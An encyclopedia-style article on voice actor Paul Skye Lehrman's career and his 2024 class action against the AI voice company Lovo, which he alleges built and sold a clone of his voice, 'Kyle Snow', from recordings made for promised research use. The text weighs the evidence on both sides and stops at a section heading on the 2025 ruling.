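# Paul Skye Lehrman: voice actor and plaintiff against the AI voice company Lovo

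## Lehrman's career and how voice-over work is paid

Paul Skye Lehrman is a New York voice-over actor who has also acted in television and film. Voice-over is recorded speech by an unseen performer, used in commercials, training videos, documentaries and games. Lehrman became more widely known in May 2024, when he and a fellow voice actor, Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, a Berkeley, California, company that sells computer-generated voices. Duffy reported for CNN in *They claim AI stole their voices. Now they’re suing* that Lehrman had taken a job in 2020 that he believed was for one-off voice samples. Years later, he says, he heard his voice in a YouTube video and on a podcast, neither of which he had recorded. He and Sage allege that Lovo copied their voices and sold the copies to its subscribers. No court has decided whether the allegation is true, and Lovo's bankruptcy halted the case in May 2026.

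### Lehrman's and Sage's credits

Most public information about Lehrman's working life comes from his own lawsuit. The fullest account is in the *Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which he and Sage filed that September and which lists him as Paul Lehrman. They say they specialize in radio and television commercials, explainer videos, e-learning, corporate narration, and recorded phone greetings and menus. They also say large organizations have sought out their work, and they name Uber, McDonald's, J.P. Morgan, the American Red Cross, Disney, Starbucks, Twitter, Airbnb and Volkswagen.

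That client list covers both Lehrman and Sage. McDonald's, Starbucks and Twitter appear again in the paragraph on Sage's own work, but no advertisers appear in the paragraph on Lehrman's, so a reader cannot tell which of the nine hired him. There is also little to check the list against, because commercials and corporate videos seldom carry credits.

Lehrman's acting credits are easier to check. The plaintiffs list "acting work" on the television series *Blue Bloods*, *New Amsterdam*, *The Resident* and *Bull*, along with an HBO movie and two supporting roles in major motion pictures, but they don't name any of the films. In *Opinion and Order*, Oetken (2025), the federal judge in the case, repeated most of this list but left out *Bull* and reduced the films to "several movies". His summary adds no independent support, because he took the facts from the complaint and presumed them true, as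 a court must when it decides whether a case may go forward. He also listed the television shows right after describing voice-over pay, so a reader could mistake them for voice-over jobs.

Lehrman's guest role as Dr. Simon Holgate in the NBC hospital drama *New Amsterdam* is the credit with the best outside support. Rotten Tomatoes' *New Amsterdam* page lists him in the cast of the tenth episode of season four, which aired on November 23, 2021. Movie Browser's *Paul Skye Lehrman* page lists the same role, along with Chet Aiken in *The Resident*. That page is weaker evidence than an episode's cast list because its data comes from TMDB, a film and television database that volunteers edit. TMDB's own entry counts five credits, but Movie Browser's page shows six.

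The Movie Browser filmography also lists Lehrman as "Student on Stairs" in *Paterno* (2018). HBO made that film, so it is probably the HBO movie mentioned in the complaint. The filmography lists him as a wrestler in *Teens Like Phil* (2012) as well. No entry clearly matches the two supporting roles in major motion pictures.

Lehrman's credits for *Blue Bloods* and *Bull* come from the complaint, and neither is in the Movie Browser filmography. Press coverage, such as CinemaBlend's *Voice Actors File Lawsuit Over AI Likeness*, also mentions the *Blue Bloods* credit but doesn't name a role or an episode, and the journalist may have got it from the plaintiffs' side. This is no reason to think either credit is false, since volunteer databases often miss small television parts.

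The filmography lists only two voice credits, a voice-over in *Heartbeat* (2016) and the character Stephen Minikin in *Blue Bison* (2021), which is very little for someone who makes his living with his voice. This may explain why the plaintiffs' law firm, Pollock Cohen (2024), introduced him in its announcement of the suit as best known for *New Amsterdam*, a screen role, even though the suit concerns his voice work.

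Sage's record is fuller than Lehrman's. According to the complaint, she has done voice-over for Febreze, Starbucks, Twitter, Audible, McDonald's and Staples, on international television, on radio and online. She has also voiced parts in two video games, *Marvel Avengers Academy* and the digital card game *Marvel Snap*. She hosts Slotomania, a mobile game that the plaintiffs say has 70 million players, and is a regular on the podcast *Beef and Dairy Network*, which they say has 40,000 monthly listeners. IMDb, which accepts contributions from users, confirms part of this. In April 2024 its *Linnea Sage* page listed her as Black Cat and Death in *Marvel Snap* and in a part on the podcast. It also listed voice roles in two other games, *Axis Football '17* and *Between the Stars*. The complaint is the only source for her advertising work, as it is for Lehrman's.

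### Session fees, usage rights and residuals

For a voice-over job, the actor records a script in a production studio or on equipment at home. Editors cut the recording, the client may ask for changes or a second reading, and the final version goes into the commercial or presentation.

The client pays a session fee for the actor's time at the microphone and a separate amount for usage rights, the agreed limits on where, for what purpose and for how long the client may use the recording. The client pays some of the money up front and may pay more later as residuals, which are payments for continued or repeated use, or as royalties, which are usually a share of what a product earns. The plaintiffs say that a typical deal is some mixture of these, and that the amount depends on the actor's name and brand value, the medium, and the length of use.

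Medium and duration affect the fee because the effort of recording is a poor guide to what a recording is worth. A line about a furniture sale takes the same few minutes to read whether it runs in one town for a weekend or across the country for a season, but the client gets far more out of the larger audience and longer run, so the actor charges more.

Taking a job can also limit an actor's later work, because a voice that has advertised one bank for months is hard to sell to a rival bank. Lehrman and Sage say in the complaint that they are careful about which products, clients and positions they endorse, and that unauthorized uses of their voices could put them in breach of contracts with other clients.

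The plaintiffs offer three prices as a guide to what actors like them earn:

| Job | Pay |
|---|---|
| Short recording for a local television tag (a line added to a commercial, such as a local dealer's address) | $150 |
| One-time sales presentation | $2,000 |
| Television commercial, 13-week run | $6,000 minimum |

A sales presentation may well take longer to record than a thirty-second commercial, but it pays a third as much because only a few people hear it, and only once. If an advertiser kept the same commercial on air for a year and paid the minimum for each of the four 13-week periods, the actor would receive $24,000 for one recording. The plaintiffs state that established actors can make much more through residuals and through daily fees that can exceed $1,000 on jobs lasting several weeks.

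By the same reasoning, a recording that no outside audience will hear should need no usage rights, so the actor can charge only the session fee. An actor therefore has to know how the client plans to use the recording before quoting a price.

These figures first appeared in Pollock Cohen's *Class Action Complaint* (2024), the original version of the suit, with a footnote to a rate guide from the Global Voice Acting Academy. A rate guide is better evidence of what actors can reasonably ask than of what they get, and the plaintiffs have an interest in showing that their work is valuable. The figures describe the trade in general, not Lehrman's own income. Oetken, also drawing on the complaint, noted only that pay per project runs from hundreds to thousands of dollars. The plaintiffs also estimate that the industry is worth more than $2 billion a year in the United States and more than $4 billion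 worldwide, but they give no source for either number.

### SAG-AFTRA and Fiverr

Union contracts cover some voice-over work. The union, SAG-AFTRA (Screen Actors Guild – American Federation of Television and Radio Artists), makes agreements with producers and other companies, called signatories, and those agreements can require fees beyond the ones already described. Both plaintiffs state that they are members. According to them, the union's Global Rule One requires members to turn down jobs that the union's contract does not cover.

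The plaintiffs cite the rule in their case against Lovo. They say they believe the company has no agreement with SAG-AFTRA for voice-over services, and they argue that it endangers their livelihood by bypassing the union's agreements. They also argue that Lovo's use of their voices without consent, and its customers' use of them, may put the two actors in "involuntary breach" of their union obligations. The disputed jobs came through Fiverr, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for digital and creative services. Lehrman worked there under the name Paulskye.

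### Text-to-speech, training and voice clones

Lovo's product, Genny, makes voice-overs differently, using text-to-speech software, which turns typed text into spoken audio. Customers pay for a subscription, upload a script, choose a voice by traits such as sex, accent and apparent age, and receive a finished recording.

The voices come from training, which means adjusting an AI model on example data until it can produce similar output. For speech, the examples are usually recordings paired with transcripts. The model generates audio from a transcript, and the training software measures how far the result is from the real recording, then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to narrow the gap. After enough rounds on enough speakers, the model can pronounce sentences that nobody in the examples read. Lovo has claimed that it built Genny with "1000s of voices".

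A model of this kind can produce a voice that belongs to no real person, or a voice clone, which is a synthetic voice built to reproduce one real person's voice and able to speak any text. In a 2023 article that the plaintiffs quote, Lovo made the same distinction, defining cloning as making a virtual copy of a real person's voice, as opposed to synthesizing an original one.

Cloning a voice takes far less material than general training, because the model has already learned how speech works and only has to learn what is distinctive about one speaker. Lovo co-founder Tom Lee said on a podcast in January 2023 that the company could capture a person's tone, character, style and accent from a reading of just 50 sentences. He said a customer could then make the voice say anything, including things the person had never said.

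The quality of the copies is harder to establish. In a January 2020 video, Lovo advertised voices "cloned to near perfection". On a BBC program in 2021, Lee declined to claim a perfect match but said one customer's wife had scored the clone of her husband's voice 9.5 out of 10. Both statements come from the seller, and one listener's score is an anecdote. For much commercial work, though, a clone only has to sound professional and like the same narrator each time, even if it would not fool the speaker's family.

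A company that hires an actor to narrate a training video has to book another session if a product's name later changes, even to replace one sentence. With a cloned voice, an employee can type the new sentence. If the company then wants to use the narration in an advertisement, the actor would ordinarily charge for the wider use, whereas Lovo told its customers that any paid plan gave them full commercial rights to what they generated, including for advertising and audiobooks. The plaintiffs dispute that Lovo had such rights in their voices to give. They said in their original complaint that a subscriber pays only the monthly subscription, with no studio session, residuals, royalties or fees. In the amended complaint, they added that the subscriber does not need the actor's consent either.

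A voice clone could still benefit the actor it copies. In 2020, one of Lovo's founders pitched the technology as a way around the limits on an actor's time, because an actor can narrate only one project at a time, while a cloned voice can be used on many at once. An actor who agreed to this and received a share of the revenue from each use might earn more, and the plaintiffs concede that Lovo may have paid some actors. Without a share, the actor has to compete with the clone for the same bookings. Lehrman and Sage say they specialize in explainer videos, e-learning and corporate narration, and that customers would use Lovo in these same fields.

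The plaintiffs cite Lovo's claim that customers had made more than seven million voice-overs with its software by January 2023. That total doesn't measure how many recordings replaced a paid session, since a subscription makes it cheap to add narration to projects that would never have had the budget for an actor.

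## How a 2020 recording job became the AI voice "Kyle Snow"

### The messages on Fiverr

In May 2020, a client with the username User25199087 contacted Lehrman on Fiverr and asked him to record some scripts. The client gave no name and did not mention Lovo. Lovo's lawyers confirmed more than three years later that one of its employees had placed the order.

The messages that followed are the firmest evidence in the dispute because, as Oetken noted, neither side questions their authenticity or denies that Lovo's agents sent them. Lehrman and Sage quote them in the *Amended Class Action Complaint*. They say the client told Lehrman on May 10 that the recording was for internal research only. When he asked on May 12 how the client would use the voice-overs, the client answered that evening that the project concerned speech synthesis with different accents and voices, and added, "Your voiceover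 will be used for academic research purposes only."

Lehrman replied that he was still working through the scripts and asked the client to guarantee that they would be used only for that research project. He also asked what the project's goal was. Shortly after midnight the client gave the guarantee but said the goal was confidential. Lehrman then asked whether his voice would be "repurposed and used in a different order". The client wrote that "the script and your finished file" were for research purposes only, without answering yes or no. On May 18 Lehrman delivered 104 recordings, and Lovo paid him $1,200.

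His question about a different order came close to describing what text-to-speech software does with a voice. Oetken summarized the reply as confirming that the client would not repurpose the script, which is slightly more than the client wrote. The difference may not matter much, since a promise to use the finished file only for research would seem to rule out selling a product made from it.

The client did say the research was about speech synthesis, the artificial production of speech. An actor who knew the term might have asked harder questions, but the plaintiffs say neither of them knew it in 2020. Lehrman took "academic research" to mean measuring qualities such as pitch, loudness and breathiness, which can help people with hearing difficulties. The word "academic" seems less accurate, because Lovo had advertised cloned voices in a video four months earlier and was pitching its technology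 to investors that spring.

Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the assurances as informal and says they came when Lehrman was already recording. His remark about "still working through the scripts" suggests that he had started. But the plaintiffs date the earliest assurance to May 10, and he delivered nothing until May 18, so he could still have withdrawn after reading all of the client's answers.

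### What the client paid for

Fiverr's terms of service also governed the sale. A general clause gives a paying client all intellectual property rights in the delivered work, including copyright. The next paragraph deals with voice-over jobs in particular and is much narrower. It divides the rights into three packages:

| Package | What the client may do with the recording | Did Lovo buy it? |
|---|---|---|
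| Basic rights | Use it forever, for any purpose except commercials and radio, television and internet commercial spots | Yes |
| Commercial Rights | Promote a product or service | No |
| Full Broadcast Rights | Use it in radio, television and internet commercials | No |

Lovo conceded in court that it had not bought either of the extra packages. The basic rights are still broad enough that a company could play a narration in its staff training course for decades without paying again. Lovo argued that these rights covered training Genny, while the plaintiffs argue that the Fiverr messages had narrowed them to research. The packages seem designed for clients who want to play the recording itself, and none obviously fits a client who wants to build a voice from it and let other people write the scripts.

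The $1,200 fee was below most of the market rates the plaintiffs cite. At their minimum rate for a television commercial, it would pay for less than three weeks on air. It comes to about $11.50 for each of the 104 recordings, though that figure means little if many were single sentences. The amount makes sense as a session fee for internal research, which is what Lehrman believed the job was, but much less as payment for a voice on sale to the public for years.

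Sage had taken a similar job seven months before Lehrman's. On October 29, 2019, the Fiverr user "tomlsg", whom the plaintiffs identify as Lovo co-founder Tom Lee, offered her work recording "test scripts for radio ads". The client told her that the recordings were for internal use and so would "not require rights of any sort". Sage asked the client to come back and buy a license if it ever broadcast them, and the client gave the same answer. Lovo paid her $400 and, in a review, described her work as better than "stellar".

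### From recordings to a voice on a menu

The plaintiffs have no direct knowledge of how Lovo turned the recordings into software. Their fullest account is in their second amended complaint of July 2025, which Lovo's lawyers summarized in their brief. They believe Lovo first trained Genny on a large collection of recordings, including theirs, to teach it the general patterns of human speech. For this training, Lovo allegedly converted the audio into spectrograms, which chart how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The software also allegedly split the speech into short sound waves and labeled each with its phoneme, the smallest unit of sound in a language.

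On this account, Lovo then trained a separate voice on Lehrman's recordings. It may have used a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to produce speech that a second model, trained alongside it, can't distinguish from human recordings. Or it may have used what the plaintiffs call likelihood training, in which a model learns to predict the patterns in spectrograms of the voice. If each of Lehrman's 104 recordings held at least one sentence, Lovo had more than twice the 50 sentences that Lee said were enough.

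Lovo objected that the plaintiffs had no basis for saying it used either method, and that naming two alternatives showed they were guessing. Its lawyers also argued that no facts showed that any named voice came from one person's recordings alone. Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) called it implausible that the company had converted the same recordings into spectrograms more than once. The technical details therefore remain open, but there is much less doubt that Lovo used Lehrman's recordings to make the voice, because an earlier letter from a lawyer for the company acknowledged it.

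Lovo named the finished voice Kyle Snow and offered it to Genny subscribers to use with their own scripts. It sold a clone of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". The plaintiffs complain about the speech generated in both voices. They also allege that Lovo played Sage's original recordings in public, but make no such allegation about Lehrman's. Lovo played part of Sage's recording next to the clone at Berkeley SkyDeck Demo Day, an investor event in spring 2020, and Oetken wrote that the company appeared to concede this.

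On June 21, 2023, Lovo listed Kyle Snow in an article on the five best male voices for text-to-speech. The article praised the voice's "upbeat tone" and recommended it for audiobooks, social media and commercials, and, at a slower speed, for explainer videos and e-learning. Lehrman's specialties include explainer videos and e-learning. Fiverr's basic rights exclude commercials.

The plaintiffs also allege that Kyle Snow was Genny's default voice from 2021 to September 2023. Their evidence is strongest for the end of that period. It includes an April 2023 tutorial in which co-founder Charlie Choi demonstrates Genny with Kyle Snow as the default, and a July 2023 tutorial from another company.

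Nobody outside Lovo knows how often customers used the voice. The plaintiffs start from Lovo's claim of seven million projects and its more than 500 voices, which would give Kyle Snow about 14,000 projects if split evenly. They argue that a default voice that Lovo ranked among its best would get far more than an even share, and that the number "could easily run into the hundreds of thousands". Oetken mentions only thousands in his summary.

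Both ends of that range are rough. Pollock Cohen's original complaint counted 600 voices, which would lower the even share to under 12,000. The plaintiffs also date the seven million to January 2023 in one paragraph of the amended complaint and to the end of 2023 in another. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Lehrman v. Lovo first amended complaint adds copyright claim* (2024) quotes the later date. To reach 200,000, Kyle Snow would need about 3 percent of all projects, or 14 times an even share. That is quite believable for a default voice, since many people never change a default, but it is inferred from users' habits rather than counted.

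### The YouTube videos and the podcast

On March 28, 2022, before Lehrman knew that anyone had synthesized his voice, a Fiverr executive invited him to add an AI option to his profile that would let customers hear how he might sound reading their script. He declined and showed Fiverr how easily a user could make a commercial that way without getting the actor's consent or paying them, or could make the actor's voice say violent or pornographic things.

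About nine days later, according to the original complaint, the plaintiffs learned of YouTube videos about Russian military equipment with narration that sounded like Lehrman, though he had not recorded it. The channel, iNTECH, had more than 336,000 subscribers. Lehrman asked the same Fiverr executive to help him identify the software that had produced the narration. The executive promised to consult Fiverr's lawyers and the company behind the AI option, which he identified as Lovo, a name Lehrman did not know.

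The matching names proved little. The executive was identifying Fiverr's business partner, not the maker of the videos, and the plaintiffs say only that they believe iNTECH used Lovo's software. Lehrman still had no way of knowing that his anonymous client from 2020 worked at Lovo.

The evidence for the podcast is much better. On June 20, 2023, *Deadline Strike Talk*, hosted by Billy Ray, released an episode about the dangers of AI that included an interview with a bot called Poe. Simon Johnson, a professor at MIT, typed Ray's questions into ChatGPT and pasted the answers into Lovo's software, which read them aloud. Lehrman and Sage say they immediately recognized the voice as his. A lawyer for MIT later confirmed in writing that Johnson's team had used a paid Lovo subscription.

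The plaintiffs also say that friends and colleagues found the voice virtually identical to Lehrman's, and attached statements from casting agents, producers and other actors. Most of these listeners knew whose voice to expect or had a connection to the plaintiffs, so their opinions are weaker evidence than MIT's confirmation. Duffy, the CNN reporter, also compared the two voices and told Lehrman the clone sounded "a lot like you".

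Lehrman heard the episode on or about June 13, 2023, according to the original complaint, or on July 11, according to the amended one. Duffy's article, which relied on the original complaint, gives the month as June. The July date is more credible, because June 13 cannot be right if the episode came out on June 20. The plaintiffs also moved the start of their investigation from June to July.

The accounts also differ on whether the podcast was the first discovery. Oetken, summarizing the amended complaint, wrote that the plaintiffs first learned of the unexpected uses from the podcast. That complaint leaves out the YouTube videos without explanation. If the original complaint is correct, Lehrman had come across an apparent copy of his voice about 15 months earlier. The two versions can be partly reconciled, because the podcast was still the first use the plaintiffs could trace to Lovo. It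 led them to Kyle Snow, then to Sage's voice in Lovo's promotional material.

### The letters of 2023

On August 18, 2023, a lawyer for Lehrman and Sage sent Lovo a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop using and marketing their voices. Lovo's lawyer replied on August 30, confirming that Lovo had obtained the recordings for Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman from two Fiverr freelancers, one with the username Paulskye, and "used these voice recordings to create the fictitious characters". Lehrman says he learned from this reply who his client had been. The plaintiffs treat the passage as an admission, and it is their strongest evidence of how Lovo made the voices.

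The lawyer, however, denied any wrongdoing and called the use "fully permissioned". The lawyer said Lovo had supplied the scripts and paid the freelancers to read them in their own voices specifically for Lovo. The plaintiffs answer that Lovo had promised both of them not to use the recordings externally. The lawyer's points show that the actors agreed to make the recordings, which nobody disputes, but not that they agreed to let Lovo sell synthetic voices made from them.

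Lovo's lawyer also wrote that the two characters were "not popular and sales are negligible". The plaintiffs point to the article on the five best male voices and to Kyle Snow's status as the default voice. An article written to attract customers is poor evidence of popularity, and a default voice can get heavy use without anyone preferring it. But use matters more than preference to an actor who would ordinarily charge for each use, and Lovo's lawyer gave no usage figures. It is also unclear what "sales" of one voice means when customers subscribe to all of them.

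The lawyer also said that Lovo had already removed both characters "to avoid any further misunderstanding". But Lovo told customers in a newsletter that it was retiring Kyle Snow, Sally Coleman and eleven other voices because their licenses were expiring. The plaintiffs reply that they never gave Lovo a license that could expire. The newsletter's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Lovo's own position, since the basic rights it bought on Fiverr last forever.

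The plaintiffs also deny that Lovo removed the voices when its lawyer said it did. They say new customers could still use both voices until the end of September 2023, and they reproduce a screenshot of Kyle Snow from September 23. After a second letter from their side, Lovo's lawyer wrote on October 11 that the company had taken down other uses of the voices. The plaintiffs say they still found Kyle Snow available on November 28. They say software developers could still use Sally Coleman in August 2024 through the interface that connects Lovo's voices to other programs. They also say Lovo's YouTube page still carried an advertisement with Kyle Snow's voice when they filed the amended complaint that September.

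## The 2024 lawsuit and what Lehrman has said in public

The 2023 letters did not settle the dispute, so Lehrman and Sage sued. Steve Cohen and Anna Menkova of the New York firm Pollock Cohen filed the case in Manhattan federal court on May 16, 2024. The lawsuit made Lehrman far better known than his television roles had.

### The press coverage

The New York Times had the story first, as Duffy acknowledged in CNN's report. Its *What Do You Do When A.I. Takes Your Voice?* opens with the two actors listening to the podcast. The podcast was about the threat AI posed to people like them, which probably helped the story spread. Broadcasters could also play the real voice next to the synthetic one and let the audience judge.

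CNN did this in a video on May 24, using a comparison the actors supplied. CBS News played Sage's two voices in June, and the BBC and Australia's ABC radio ran interviews in August and September. According to Pollock Cohen's *Voice Clones Pose An 'Existential Crisis' For Actors* (2025), the Los Angeles Times included both actors in a feature the following March. The plaintiffs quoted the CNN, CBS and ABC journalists in their amended complaint as people who had heard the likeness.

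### The proposed class and the $5 million

Lehrman and Sage sued for themselves and a proposed class of actors. The class would include any actor for whom Lovo had done one of the following without permission or "proper compensation": used the actor's voice to create or improve Genny, sold an AI copy of the voice, or used the actor's name or stage name in marketing. The first category is the broadest because it covers people whose voices never appeared on Lovo's menu. The phrase "proper compensation" could also bring in actors who had agreed to the work but were paid too little, and a court would then have to decide what proper pay was.

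Pollock Cohen estimated the class at "many hundreds and perhaps thousands of actors" in the original complaint, but only "many hundreds" in the amended one. Both estimates rely on Lovo's boast about the number of voices behind Genny, and neither complaint names another actor whom Lovo misled. The plaintiffs also concede in the *Amended Class Action Complaint* that Lovo may have had permission for some voices, taken others from public sources and synthesized the rest.

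Brittain reported for Reuters, in *AI Voiceover Company Stole Voices of Actors, New York Lawsuit Claims*, that the actors sought at least $5 million for the class, and Duffy wrote that they wanted more than $5 million. Both are fair readings of the plaintiffs' closing list of requests, which includes damages, "trebled, in an amount exceeding $5,000,000, to be determined by proof".

The same number appears near the start of the complaint because the plaintiffs cite a federal law that lets a federal court hear a class action like this one if more than $5 million is at stake. The figure therefore looks more like a way to meet that threshold than an estimate of what the actors had lost. Shared among 500 class members, $5 million would come to $10,000 each, less than the plaintiffs' minimum rate for two 13-week runs of a television commercial. It is unclear from the wording whether the total is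 before or after tripling.

The plaintiffs also asked for punitive damages, civil penalties, legal costs, the return of Lovo's gains and a jury trial. They sought an injunction too, a court order forbidding Lovo to continue. That could matter as much as the money to an actor whose synthetic voice was still in a Lovo advertisement.

### What the amended complaint added

On September 25, 2024, the plaintiffs replaced their 37-page complaint with a 71-page one. It made sixteen claims instead of eight, partly because the plaintiffs repeated three of the original claims on behalf of Lovo's customers.

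| Claim | May 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law (commercial use of a living person's voice without written consent) | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive practices and false advertising under New York law | Yes | Yes |
| False affiliation and false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law | Yes | Yes |
| Unjust enrichment | Yes | Yes |
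| Fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with the actors' business relationships | Yes | No |
| Breach of contract | No | Yes |
| Copyright infringement | No | Yes |
| Conversion (taking control of someone else's property) | No | Yes |
| Unfair competition under state law | No | Yes |

The copyright claims concern the recordings, because copyright protects a particular recording and not the voice on it. Kristelia Garcia, a law professor at Georgetown, made this distinction in Marketplace's *Voice-over artists allege an AI company cloned their voices in lawsuit* (2024), a story the BBC produced. She said the thing being copied in such cases is "a piece of someone's personality", which the right of publicity covers. The plaintiffs could also use copyright to object to what Lovo did with the audio files, including using them to train Genny.

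In the United States, the owner of a recording generally has to register it before suing over it. Lehrman's two registrations took effect on June 24 and July 25, 2024, and the Copyright Office approved them in August. Chat GPT Is Eating the World suggested that the plaintiffs may have been waiting for these approvals, and they filed the new complaint 30 days after the last one. But a registration takes effect on the day the office receives a complete application, so Lehrman seems to have applied only after the lawsuit began.

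The new plaintiff was an anonymous customer, "John Doe", who would represent tens of thousands of people who had used the disputed voices. The plaintiffs argue that Lovo sold these customers commercial rights it did not own and so exposed them to lawsuits from the actors. Read literally, this second class might include the MIT team that used an apparent clone of Lehrman's voice on the podcast. The alliance is awkward because the customers share a side and lawyers with the actors who might sue them. The plaintiffs say their interests do not conflict with those of the other class members.

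Moreno (2024), in *AI Co. Seeks To Dismiss Actors' Class Action Over Voice Use*, quoted Lovo's criticism of a "kitchen-sink approach" with "very few new relevant facts". The "kitchen-sink" criticism is understandable, but the other understates the additions, which include the fullest quotations from Lovo's 2023 letter and MIT's confirmation that its team had used Lovo. However, the plaintiffs had held both documents since 2023 and could have quoted them the first time.

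### The evidence that Kyle Snow is Lehrman's voice

In July 2024, Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc* reported Lovo's argument that the actors had not plausibly shown the voices were theirs rather than computer-generated. A voice could be both, since a voice clone is computer-generated by definition. The important questions are whether Lovo made the Kyle Snow voice from Lehrman's recordings and whether it sounds enough like him that listeners would mistake it for his.

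The 2023 letter in which Lovo's own lawyer acknowledged the use of Lehrman's recordings is strong evidence that the company used them. It does not establish that Lovo used only his recordings for the voice, or show how good the copy was.

Lovo's marketing is weaker evidence for Lehrman than for Sage. The plaintiffs say her voice was one of the five in the January 2020 video that Lovo advertised as "cloned to near perfection". That video came out four months before Lehrman first recorded for Lovo, and the article in which a founder called Lovo's copies practically indistinguishable from the real voice came out less than a month before. These statements are evidence that Lovo cloned voices and advertised that it did, but none of the marketing the plaintiffs quote describes Kyle Snow as a clone.

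The plaintiffs rely on listeners to show the resemblance. An exhibit to the amended complaint contains "unsworn" declarations that two professionals made under penalty of perjury.

Tim Friedlander, a voice actor and president of the National Association of Voice Actors, compared samples of Lehrman's voice and the synthetic one for pitch, tone, timbre and phrasing. He described Lehrman's voice as slightly "buzzy", with a narrow, controlled pitch range and a faint speech trait, as if the tongue were larger at the back than at the front. He heard all of these traits in the synthetic voice too and concluded that it was a clone. Several shared traits are stronger evidence than one, because an unrelated voice is less likely to have them all.

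Lauren Charkow, a casting director who has worked for Visa and Nike, spent a month listening to Lehrman, both live and recorded, and to several examples of Kyle Snow. She found the voices "remarkably similar" and thought most clients could not tell them apart. Her opinion is more cautious than Friedlander's, since two voices can be similar without one being a copy of the other.

Both of them knew whose voice to expect, as did the plaintiffs' other listeners. Friedlander also leads an association for voice actors like Lehrman. Neither described a blind test, in which listeners who know Lehrman's voice would try to pick out the Kyle Snow voice from a dozen similar male voices.

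The BBC made a slightly better comparison. In its video, which Sozai's *Voice artists sue tech company* transcribes by machine, a Lovo advertisement plays and Lehrman then reads the same script aloud. Using the same words removes one difference between the samples, but an actor who has just heard a line can match its pace and emphasis, perhaps without meaning to.

In the original complaint, the plaintiffs argued that Genny's "inferior voice quality" had harmed their voices and brands. In the amended complaint, they dropped that point and argued that customers used the software instead of hiring actors. The second argument fits much better with their claim that the podcast voice was identical to Lehrman's, although a clone could fool a client and still be worse than the actor.

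### Lehrman's own statements

Lehrman's public remarks are mainly about consent and control. He said in Pollock Cohen's announcement of the suit that actors make careful choices about their careers and that Lovo had "hijacked our voices, using them in ways we could neither foresee nor approve." He told the Times that he and Sage had pulled their car over in "absolute disbelief" when they heard the podcast, and he told the BBC that the moment was disturbing and terrifying.

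In the BBC video, he said they had no choice but to stand up to companies that develop technology "that way", and added, "it's not innovation anymore, it's just exploitation." The phrase "that way" limits his criticism to how Lovo had got its voices, not AI in general.

Lehrman's account of the recording job in these interviews is a little stronger than the written messages. He told the BBC he had asked whether the client would change the order of his audio or use it separately, "and they said no." The client's written promise of research use may well amount to a no, but the client never explicitly wrote that answer. Marketplace quoted him as saying that the request "put up a red flag", which is consistent with the number of questions he asked but less consistent with the statement in the amended complaint that he had no reason to doubt the answers.

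Lehrman's position on payment comes mostly from the lawsuit and is not entirely consistent. The plaintiffs say at one point that Lehrman would have refused the job if he had known about the cloning. Elsewhere they say that he and Sage would have refused or "would have sought greater compensation". His rejection of Fiverr's AI option in 2022 suggests that he would have refused. The plaintiffs may have mentioned compensation for legal reasons, since it is easier to base damages on a missed fee than on a lost chance to refuse.

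Neither complaint identifies a job that Lehrman lost to Kyle Snow. The argument that he loses work to the clone rests on predictions, and the best come from Friedlander and Charkow. Clients often pay extra for an actor's promise not to voice a competitor's product. Lehrman cannot promise this if he doesn't know who has used his clone, and Charkow expected clients to avoid the problem by hiring someone else. Friedlander added that a human actor can turn down a script, while a synthetic voice "cannot refuse", and that a widely used clone could make clients tire of a voice sooner. These are sensible predictions from people who know the business, but a client's testimony about an actual booking would be stronger evidence.

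Some of the most quoted lines from the case are Sage's. She said she felt violated, and she worried that Lovo could sell their voices to pornographers or political extremists. She also told the BBC that people had expected AI to fold the laundry, not to replace human creative work. Lehrman had himself raised the risk of violent and pornographic audio when he turned down Fiverr's option.

Their lawyer, Cohen, has tied the case to the recent actors' strike. Pollock Cohen's *How To Protect the Property-Right in One's Own Voice* (2024) summarizes an article in which he discussed the NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a 2026 version, according to RIAA's *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors* (2026). Lehrman does not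 endorse the bill in any of his quoted remarks, and his lawyer's interest in it is not evidence of his own view.

### Lovo's public position on consent

Lovo denied wrongdoing, according to the Times, but otherwise said little to the press. It did not immediately respond to CNN or Reuters and did not answer the BBC's repeated requests for comment. Its side of the dispute comes mostly from its website, its founders' earlier statements and its court filings.

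Lovo told customers that it respected voice actors' rights. According to the plaintiffs, Lovo and Tom Lee also said that they get strict permission before cloning an actor and have partnerships with some actors. In the original complaint, the plaintiffs say Lovo claimed on its website to have agreements with actors and to pay them appropriately. In the amended complaint, they say only that Lovo implied this. Either version is compatible with their case, because a company can have a proper licensing program and still sell two voices that never went through it.

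Lovo's treatment of famous voices makes its general assurances harder to accept. It invited customers to "clone any voice" and illustrated the offer with thinly disguised celebrities such as "Barack Yo Mama" and "Cocoon O'Brien". Lovo did tell customers not to use cloned voices to imitate celebrities, except for personal entertainment, but the plaintiffs say this notice was buried deep in the website. Pollock Cohen acknowledged that it did not know whether the celebrities had given permission.

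On September 13, 2019, before Lovo hired either plaintiff, Lee wrote in a Medium article that some people feared others would use their voices "unbeknownst to them, or in malicious, illegal ways". He thought they were right to be concerned, but he wanted law and ethics to develop alongside the technology without a "divisive confrontation". Less than seven weeks later, the Fiverr user whom the plaintiffs identify as Lee offered Sage her recording job and assured her that it was for internal use. The article does not prove that he meant to mislead her, since Lovo's plans for the recordings could have changed afterward, but it makes it difficult to argue that nobody at Lovo had thought about consent.

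## The 2025 court ruling and Lovo's bankruptcy

Lovo first asked the court to dismiss the case in July 2024, when its lawyers called the original complaint "a tale filled with pathos and the woes of artificial intelligence", as reported in Law360's *AI Co. Says Actors Can't Prove Voices Are Theirs In IP Suit* (2024). Lovo asked again that November, after the actors had amended the complaint. Judge J. Paul Oetken decided the second motion on July 10, 2025, in a 60-page opinion.

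### What the judge had to decide

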